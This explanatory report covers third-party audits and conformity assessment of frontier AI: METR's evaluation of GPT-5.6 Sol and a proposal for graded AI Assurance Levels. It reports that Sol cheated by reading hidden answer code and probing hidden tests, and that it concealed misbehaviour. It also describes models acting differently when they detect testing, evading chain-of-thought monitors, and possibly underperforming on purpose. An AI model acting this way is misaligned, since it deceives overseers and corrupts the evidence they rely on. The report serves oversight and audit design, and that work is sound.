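# Third-party audits and conformity assessment of frontier AI, and their use in regulatory enforcement

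## What an audit, an evaluation and a conformity assessment are

A third-party audit of frontier AI is an outside body's examination of a company that builds AI models near the limit of current capability, or of one of its models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors still do much of their safety testing in-house. Outside bodies now also test some of the models, examine how the companies make safety decisions and, under some laws, certify AI systems before sale. Regulators and courts can use the results. How much weight the results carry depends on what the outside body checked, which rules it checked against, and how thoroughly.

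Engineers who certify products use one set of terms, accountants use another, and AI researchers have borrowed from both. An invented example helps to keep the terms apart, in which a lab launches a model and states that the model refuses requests for help in making a pathogen more dangerous.

### From a test to a certificate

An evaluation measures something, such as how often a model refuses forbidden requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models and systems or of the organisations that run them. An evaluation needs no pass mark. A finding that the model refused 291 of 300 forbidden requests is complete without a judgement on whether 97% is good enough.

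Verification is checking whether a stated claim is true. If the lab has published the figure of 97%, a verifier can repeat the test or go through the logs to check it. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard published by the international bodies ISO and IEC, applies verification to claims about past events and results already obtained. Claims about future use call for validation, which can only confirm that a claim is plausible. The lab's statement contains both kinds of claim. An outsider can verify that the model refused 97% of a set of requests in October, but the claim that it "refuses such requests" is also a forecast of how it will respond to users next month.

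An audit is a structured examination in which an independent party checks something against stated criteria and reports its findings. The auditor has to know the criteria before starting, because they determine which information to collect. Suppose a lab has a written rule that no model goes on sale unless it refuses 95% of requests on a named test set and the head of safety has signed the release. The auditor would examine both the model and the paperwork, and might discover that the head of safety signed three days after the launch, which no test of the model could reveal.

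Conformity assessment is the demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. ISO/IEC uses it as an umbrella term that covers testing, inspection, audit and certification, and the result can be negative. In product law, the term has a narrower meaning, the procedure that a product must go through before sale. Sometimes the maker carries out this procedure alone, and sometimes the law requires an outside body (in the European Union, a "notified body" that a member state has designated).

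A successful assessment ends with a statement of conformity, which is called a declaration if the maker issues it and certification if a third party does. Accreditation is an authority's statement that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. So a lab could declare that its model meets a biology-refusal standard, a testing firm could certify it, and an accreditation body could accredit the testing firm without seeing the model. According to a note in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, none of these statements is in itself a legal guarantee. Any legal force comes from a statute or contract that refers to the statement.

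### Who does the checking

A first-party check is a lab's check of its own model. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the model, such as a hospital group testing it before buying. A third-party check comes from a person or body that is independent of the lab and has no user's interest in the model.

If the lab hires a consultant and controls the consultant's work, the check is still first-party, even if the report carries the consultant's name. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a regulator that enforces product law for the benefit of consumers is a second party, like the buyers. Independence, meaning freedom from another's control, is different from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome. An audit firm that the lab pays but cannot direct may well be independent, but its impartiality may suffer if it wants the lab to renew its contract.

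### Criteria, and why safety frameworks matter

An audit starts with criteria, which are the rules, standards or company commitments the auditor will judge against. "Is the model safe?" is too vague to be a criterion, because two competent auditors could look at the same evidence and answer differently. For frontier AI, the most specific criteria available are often in the developer's own safety framework, a published document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, for example from biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A typical framework contains capability thresholds, a commitment to run tests that show whether a model has crossed one, and a rule about what happens if it has. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

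*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of review. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its safety framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework, as the company carries it out, is good enough for the risk. A company whose framework required only a 50% refusal rate could easily pass the first but fail the second. The paper uses the word "review" because "audit" tends to imply a legal duty, a more formal process and a higher level of confidence, though many people use the words loosely.

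Auditors can rarely check a framework as it is written. Homewood and colleagues discuss translating it into controls, each of which an auditor can mark as present or absent. For example, "We test for biological risk before release" might become three controls: a test plan dated before the launch, a record that the test ran on the released version, and a named person's approval. The alternative is to translate the framework into processes and rate how mature each one is, which leaves more room for judgement.

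Another weakness is that the company can rewrite the criteria. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For 64% of the material changes, the developer's own account of the revision did not tell readers both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The share drops to 30% if a partial mention counts as disclosure. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. In nine cases a developer changed the text of a file but kept the same web address or version label. The exact percentages need some caution, since a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently of Zhu. Whatever the exact figures, an auditor has to fix the version of the framework at the outset and keep a copy. Otherwise a lab that misses its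 95% threshold in March could change it to 90% by June, and the auditor might have no record of the original commitment.

### Scope, access and evidence

An audit's scope sets which model, configuration and period it covers, and how much of the company around the model. A finding can be correct about what was examined and still mislead about the rest, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. In the biology case, the auditor might test the public chatbot while selected customers get a version with fewer safeguards, or test it in a week when a filter was stricter than usual. Refusals may also come from a separate filter in front of the model, in which case the statement "the model refuses" is true only of the product.

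Access is what the company lets the auditor see. With black-box access, the auditor sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer does. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the auditor sees everything, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Access can also include staff and company records. Homewood and colleagues list organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews and monitoring systems among the sources a reviewer could use. To find out where the refusals come from, our auditor would want a version of the model with the filters switched off.

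Auditors usually ask for more access and companies resist, because deep access can expose trade secrets and personal data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, varying how far the auditor could see into the audited model, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was.

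- Estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access.
- Detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to some other input. Here access was decisive.
- Spotting lies by large language models. The first step into the model's hidden layers gave most of the benefit, and on kinds of lie that the network had not met in training, more access did not always help.

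The first two jobs used small classifiers that the researchers built for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to frontier models, and none of the jobs involved measuring refusal of dangerous requests. The pattern is still plausible, because counting refusals takes little more than many queries, while an auditor who suspects that the lab has substituted a better-behaved model needs deeper access to the system.

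*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the general standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for work other than auditing or reviewing past financial information, distinguishes the quantity of evidence, called sufficiency, from its quality, called appropriateness. If the model had refused all 300 requests, a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of trials) would put its true failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That would still allow up to about 1,000 dangerous answers in 100,000 requests. The estimate also holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, and real users can rephrase a request or work up to it over a long conversation. Sending 3,000 more single prompts would therefore improve the sufficiency of the evidence but not its appropriateness. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal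 safety evaluations*, a November 2026 paper from Anthropic similarly said that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations.

### Findings, opinion and the two levels of assurance

A finding is the result of comparing the auditor's evidence with the criteria. Accountants call it a misstatement when a company's information differs from what the criteria, correctly applied, would give. Misstatements can be deliberate or accidental, and they include omissions. It would be a misstatement if the lab's 97% came from an earlier version of the model, or if the lab left out a second test on which the model refused only 80%. A misstatement matters for the result if it is material, meaning that it could reasonably affect the decisions of people who rely on the information.

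The auditor uses the findings to form an opinion or, more broadly, a conclusion. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), a set of specimen reports on companies' environmental and social disclosures, includes the four usual kinds. An unmodified conclusion is clean, and a qualified conclusion is clean except for a particular matter. An adverse conclusion means that errors affect the information as a whole. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to reach a conclusion, usually for lack of evidence. An auditor may therefore issue a disclaimer if a lab refuses to hand over its test logs, and outsiders should not mistake this for a clean result.

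Accountants also give the conclusion one of two levels of confidence, and the difference matters to anyone using an audit in a dispute. They define both levels by engagement risk, the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the lab's refusal figure is fairly stated according to its published method." To do this, the auditor might write new requests, run them on the version that customers use, and trace the published figure back to the raw logs.

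In limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk than in reasonable assurance. The conclusion is worded negatively, for example that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the report is not fairly presented. Interviews, a reading of the lab's test report and a small repeat test might be enough. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), which explains the board's sustainability standard, there is no minimum amount of work. Limited assurance ranges from just above a level that raises users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance. However, if something suggests a material misstatement, the auditor must keep investigating until the evidence shows either that one is unlikely or that one exists.

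Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The public tends to expect more, for example, that a clean audit rules out fraud. Auditors call this difference the expectations gap. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that frontier AI audits carry an explicit grade on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

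### Follow-up

The company receives the report, and sometimes the public gets a shorter version. What happens next varies widely. The options that Homewood and colleagues set out for a company with failings include carrying on as before and delaying a release until it has fixed the important ones. A certifier has more control over what follows, because it can repeat its checks at intervals, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

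This last step is harder for AI than for a kettle. The lab may change the model, the filter or the instructions behind the chatbot within days of the auditor's visit, so a finding from October may describe a product that is no longer sold by December. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding expire after a set period, or sooner if its assumptions stop holding.

### Four ways an audit can serve enforcement

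The law can require an audit before a product is sold. In the European Union, for instance, a company cannot sell pacemakers until an outside body has certified them. In such cases the enforcer mostly checks that the certificate exists and is genuine.

An audit can supply evidence of a breach. If the auditor finds that a company did not do what a law or its own public statement required, a regulator or claimant can rely on that finding. For example, when an independent audit shows that an American university spent a federal grant on things the grant did not cover, the agency that awarded the grant can demand the money back.

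Brundage and colleagues expect that a favourable audit could also help to clear a developer in a lawsuit by showing that it followed recognised good practice. Some regulators reward companies for auditing. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, can waive much of the fine for a company that finds its own violation through an audit, reports it promptly and corrects it.

An audit can also lead to a later standard. Regulators and courts may come to expect everyone else to undergo the same checks as the first audits and give auditors the same access. American building codes, for example, refer to fire and electrical standards that Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body, wrote for its own product checks.

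The same document can serve some of these uses better than others. If the auditor gives only limited assurance and finds nothing wrong, the lab has a fairly weak defence, because the auditor may not have looked very hard. But a signature dated three days after the launch is good evidence of a breach, even if the auditor who found it checked little else.

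## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and what one evaluation can establish

In June 2026, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR produced three estimates of how long a task the model could complete. The highest was more than twenty times the lowest, and METR did not trust any of them. This was an evaluation and not an audit, because METR measured what the model could do and did not examine how OpenAI decided to release it. Such measurements still matter to enforcement, because a law that places duties on the most capable models cannot be applied without a way to identify them.

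### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model spends working. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page METR updates as it tests new models, explains the method.

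METR starts with tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

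The model then attempts each task six times. It runs in a scaffold, software that gives a model tools and lets it take many steps in a row. Human reviewers look at any attempt that seems to involve cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by a research group that tracks AI progress, the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of that time. It can be written as

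p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, whatever b is. Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and b is 1. The curve then predicts that it will succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks.

The curve averages very uneven results. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So knowing a model's horizon is not enough to tell whether it can do a particular two-hour task.

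### Three scores for one model

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

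METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours.

A hypothetical example shows why the scoring has such a large effect. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a 16-hour task: two honest successes, two failures and two cheats. Its success rate is 33% if the tester counts cheats as failures, 50% if the tester discards them and 67% if the tester counts them as successes. The estimated horizon could therefore be below, at or above 16 hours. Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for those tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to more than five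 years of full-time work.

Each way of scoring can be defended. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to test whether the model can do the work, but it could understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have succeeded without one. Discarding the attempts overstates the model's ability if it cheats mostly when it is stuck, because this removes failures, even though the method seems neutral. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although getting at a hidden answer can also take skill. METR also thought that the prompts and the wording of the tasks could affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have had fewer doubtful attempts to score.

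METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The usual scoring would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

### What METR concluded and what it had seen

METR still reached a conclusion about automated AI research, in which AI develops better AI without people. It did not believe that Sol would make this possible, or that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures, so a regulator who wanted to use it would have to check those too.

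OpenAI gave METR access to Sol through an API, the connection developers use to send requests to a model. METR could use the final version and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests it lacks the usual safeguards. It could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI supplied instructions for running Sol in OpenAI's coding software, answers to a METR questionnaire about risk and some information about internal incidents. METR's list of what it received does not include the model's weights or direct access to OpenAI's internal systems.

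In these tests and incidents, the model sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect these faults and was willing to report them, it would probably also notice worse ones. METR expected to worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because such a model might have learned to hide them. It added that an ordinary test before release cannot settle whether a model is hiding faults, and that doing so requires deep access to internal systems. This is one argument for putting outside assessors inside the labs.

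METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said their review, which by an informal understanding covered only confidential information, had not changed its conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A court should probably give less weight to a favourable result obtained on these terms, because OpenAI could have blocked an unfavourable one.

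### An invented rule at 40 hours

Suppose a state law requires a lab to get a regulator's approval before releasing any model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours or more. The law does not mention cheating. A lab releases a model without approval, and an outside tester gets the same results that METR got for Sol. The example is hypothetical, but the scores are real.

| How the tester treats cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Result under the invented law |
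|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No approval needed |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Approval needed |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Approval needed |

The model made the same attempts in every row, so whether the lab broke the law depends only on how those attempts are scored. The lab's lawyers would say that counting cheating as failure is standard practice, while the regulator's lawyers would say that the law is about dangerous abilities and that a model able to get at hidden answers has many of them.

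Who bears the burden of proof could matter as much as the estimate. If the tester discards the cheating attempts, the interval extends far above and below the 40-hour threshold, so a regulator would struggle to prove with any confidence that the model was over it, and a lab would struggle to prove that the model was under it. Even with the scoring that favours the lab, the top of the interval is right at the threshold.

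The legislature could fix some of this by specifying the tasks, the scaffold, the treatment of cheating and which end of the interval counts. But the test also changes over time. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The same model would have been below a three-hour legal threshold under the old version and above it under the new one. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis that had also affected its figures. If the law named one version, the test would soon be outdated, but if it followed every update, a private organisation could change which models cross the threshold.

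Several US state laws instead set their threshold at 10^26 training operations. Training compute is a crude guide to what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it from its own records.

### Too few long tasks

A 40-hour threshold would also fall where METR has very little data. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, with estimates for the rest. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because they depend heavily on extending the fitted curve beyond most of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the collection as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do almost all of it.

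Longer tasks are expensive to make. A forum post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

Mistakes in the human times carry over into the models' scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so Sol's 11.3 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours. The rate at which horizons grow moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That stability helps forecasters, who care about the trend, but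 it does not help a regulator decide whether one model is over a fixed threshold. The analysis is a forum post, and AI wrote most of the code, so the figures need further checking.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time, and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

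Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and clear results and which human testers start with little background, as new hires would. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that by October 2026 the company's agents could complete 46% of its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's figures do not prove METR's wrong, because they come from a different mix of tasks and rely on the company's own estimates of difficulty. But a law that mentioned "40 hours" without specifying the kind of work would leave much open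 to dispute.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to real research, but some need human graders, whose judgement lawyers can dispute more easily than a computer's pass or fail.

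### Getting a model to do its best

A low score may mean only that the tester did not bring out the model's full ability. Researchers call this effort elicitation, and it includes choosing prompts, tools and a scaffold that suit the model. METR tries these out on a small practice set before the main test, then checks whether the model had enough room to finish its work. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

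When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old software. o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. The gap does not seem to have been large in general. On the enlarged collection of tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. But METR was trying to get the models to perform well both times. A lab that would face extra duties after a high score has a reason not to try very hard, and a tester with a few days' access may not know which tools would have helped.

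### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that models acted covertly much less often in tests after being trained not to. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

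More recent evidence suggests that awareness is getting harder to spot. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the person seemed to work at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said newer ones no longer do so visibly.

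OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than Sol, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. thezvi quotes both findings from OpenAI's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

How much this matters depends on what the test is for. If a law requires a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, better behavior during testing can make the product look safer than it is. Tests of ability are less vulnerable to this problem, because a model has to fail on purpose to mislead the tester. For GPT-5, METR used AI to read through the model's reasoning, asked OpenAI to complete a checklist, and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). That check gets weaker if the reasoning no longer shows what the model has noticed.

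Auditors disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that testers need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that sampling ordinary use does not let testers anticipate new problems.

### Models that change after the test

METR tested the final version of Sol, which avoids the problem of a lab submitting an early draft. But a developer can retrain a model or give it better tools after the test. METR addressed this with a forecast in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model. It had already judged that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through a model copying itself out of human control. It treated the new model as one of those improvements, with a time horizon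 of about 2 hours 42 minutes and no changes to its tools, design or training that mattered for the risk.

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, this is closer to validation than verification, since it concerns a claim about the future. It may be a sensible way to manage risk between tests. But a forecast about a family of models would not be enough to prove a breach, because a regulator would need evidence about the version on sale at the time.

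### METR's assessments since September

In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. METR had API access for ten business days and used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR said it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. A regulator could use the summary as background, but it does not show whether Anthropic followed its own rules.

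METR's next study examined Anthropic as well as its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation that used benchmark scores, staff interviews and informal polls. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though people don't always judge their own productivity well.

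This is much richer evidence than a time horizon, but outsiders cannot check most of it. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and tell readers where they depended on redacted material. It also said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. A regulator building a case on such a study would need a legal power to see what Anthropic removed, and might then interpret the evidence differently from METR.

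### When a test is enough

Despite these problems, a test can show that a model has a capability, such as writing a working attack on a piece of software. Poor prompting, deliberate underperformance and a shortage of long tasks can hide that ability, but they cannot make a model that lacks it succeed. A failure proves much less, because the next tester may get the model to succeed with better tools.

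A successful attempt is enough for enforcement when the legal question is whether a model can do something specific, and when the success is genuine. Someone has to read the record of the attempt to rule out cheating, a scoring error or an answer the model had already seen in training. The tester also has to show that the law covers the version it tested, and keep enough detail for another expert to repeat the work. One success in 100 attempts may be enough if the law addresses attackers who can keep trying, but not if it addresses what a model does reliably.

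A rough measurement can also be good enough if the result is far from the legal threshold. If the invented law had set its threshold at four hours, Sol would have exceeded it however METR scored the cheating, since even the lowest interval starts at five hours.

METR's view that Sol could not automate AI research is harder to use as evidence, because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. It could help OpenAI show that it sought an outside opinion before relying on its own, but it is weaker proof that Sol lacked the ability. The cheating is much easier to prove. If OpenAI had promised that Sol would follow the rules of a task, the records of Sol reading hidden source code would be strong evidence that the promise was false.

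## The proposal for full audits of frontier AI companies

METR's test of Sol covered one model, which METR reached through an API, and OpenAI could have blocked some of the conclusions. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years as a policy researcher and adviser before leaving in October 2024, wants outsiders to examine whole companies. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that the labs "kind of write their own rules". In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit that promotes outside audits. At the same time, he and co-authors at dozens of organisations published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes the four AI Assurance Levels.

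Under the proposal's definition, a frontier AI auditor verifies a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, which can come from the company's own policies, the law or industry best practice. The evaluation matters because a company can make claims that are true but nearly meaningless, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system". Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information.

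The proposal applies to companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Brundage and colleagues prefer this measure to a count of the operations used in training, because more of a model's ability now comes from later stages of training and from the computing power it uses while answering. They leave out models whose weights anyone can download, which raise different problems.

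### Why the audit covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies largely to avoid abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part of a company leads to wrong conclusions about the rest. For example, an auditor who tests only the public chatbot may never see the research model that staff use.

Safeguards that work separately can fail in combination. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack but complete each step for a user who splits the work into harmless-looking requests. A lab can also protect its public service well but leave its stored weights exposed, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any of the lab's filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

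Under the proposal, auditors would examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. A lab that cannot account for a large share of its computing power may keep poor records, or it may have trained a model that it has not disclosed. Governance includes who approves a release, who writes the safety documents and what pressures those people face. If an auditor learns in interviews that managers rush the safety team, the auditor has a reason to trust the team's documents less.

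Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk that an audit should cover: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. By their reading, California's and New York's frontier AI laws leave out the last. They found that their list covered all of the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents, except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. Those exceptions may remove many entries, so the check is weaker than it sounds.

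### The four levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how good the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Each level in the table includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | What the audit covers | Access | Duration | What it could detect | What it could miss |
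|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | API access to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's reasoning text; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take skill to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
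| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, plus company practices more broadly | Some model internals; samples of logs; computing records; safety decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | Months at least | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
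| AAL-3, high | All company activities | Full access to all models and training data; internal safety communications; authority to examine anything | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs; changes that undo earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high | All company activities, including physical sites and chips | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections; several independent audit teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

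The invented lab described earlier claims a 97% refusal rate, and its rules require the head of safety to sign before a launch. An AAL-1 auditor would send the model new biology questions and would notice if it refused only 60% of them. The auditor would also read the release rule and ask staff whether the company had followed it, but would largely take their word. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the lab's own tests, check that customers get the version the lab tested, and find from the release records that the signature came three days late.

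An AAL-2 auditor might still miss a version with fewer safeguards that the company sells to one large customer. An AAL-3 audit would cover that version, and the auditor would follow release decisions as the company made them. If staff had tampered with the system that feeds records to the auditor, only an AAL-4 audit would have much chance of detecting it.

### Why start with AAL-1 and AAL-2

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It suggests that "most advanced" might mean companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time.

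AAL-1 is a practical minimum because evaluators can already do audits at that level. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for the largest labs. Access to sensitive information and the number of people who can do the work limit audits more than cost does.

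At AAL-2, auditors begin to rely on what they see for themselves, which matters most where a mistake would have serious consequences or a company has strong reasons to cut corners. The proposal projected that this level would be possible by the middle of 2026 if labs and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect trade secrets. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic in the autumn resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length and its use of staff interviews. But METR was estimating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not checking whether the company follows its safety rules.

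### What stands in the way of the upper levels

Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the start of 2026. An auditor at these levels has to know that nothing important is missing, which is very hard to show because an employee could switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

Auditors could search for such gaps by accounting for a lab's computing power. If they know how many chips the lab has and what each one did, they can work out the largest training run it could have hidden. A cheaper method is to pay whistleblowers who report hidden systems.

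The records that would resolve an auditor's doubts are often the ones a lab most wants to protect. Arms-control inspectors face the same difficulty. Cryptography may partly solve this problem for AI audits. In a zero-knowledge proof, the lab publishes a tamper-evident digital fingerprint of its system, then produces a mathematical proof that the system with this fingerprint has a certain property. An outsider can check the proof without seeing the system. The technique currently takes too much computing power to use on frontier models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a different method, in which protected hardware kept each side's material secret during a test, but only on small models not in commercial use.

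High assurance also has to remain valid as the company changes its product. The proposal suggests devices that send a small, agreed stream of data out of a data centre and cannot carry commands back in, or auditors who work inside the company, as some US bank and nuclear inspectors do.

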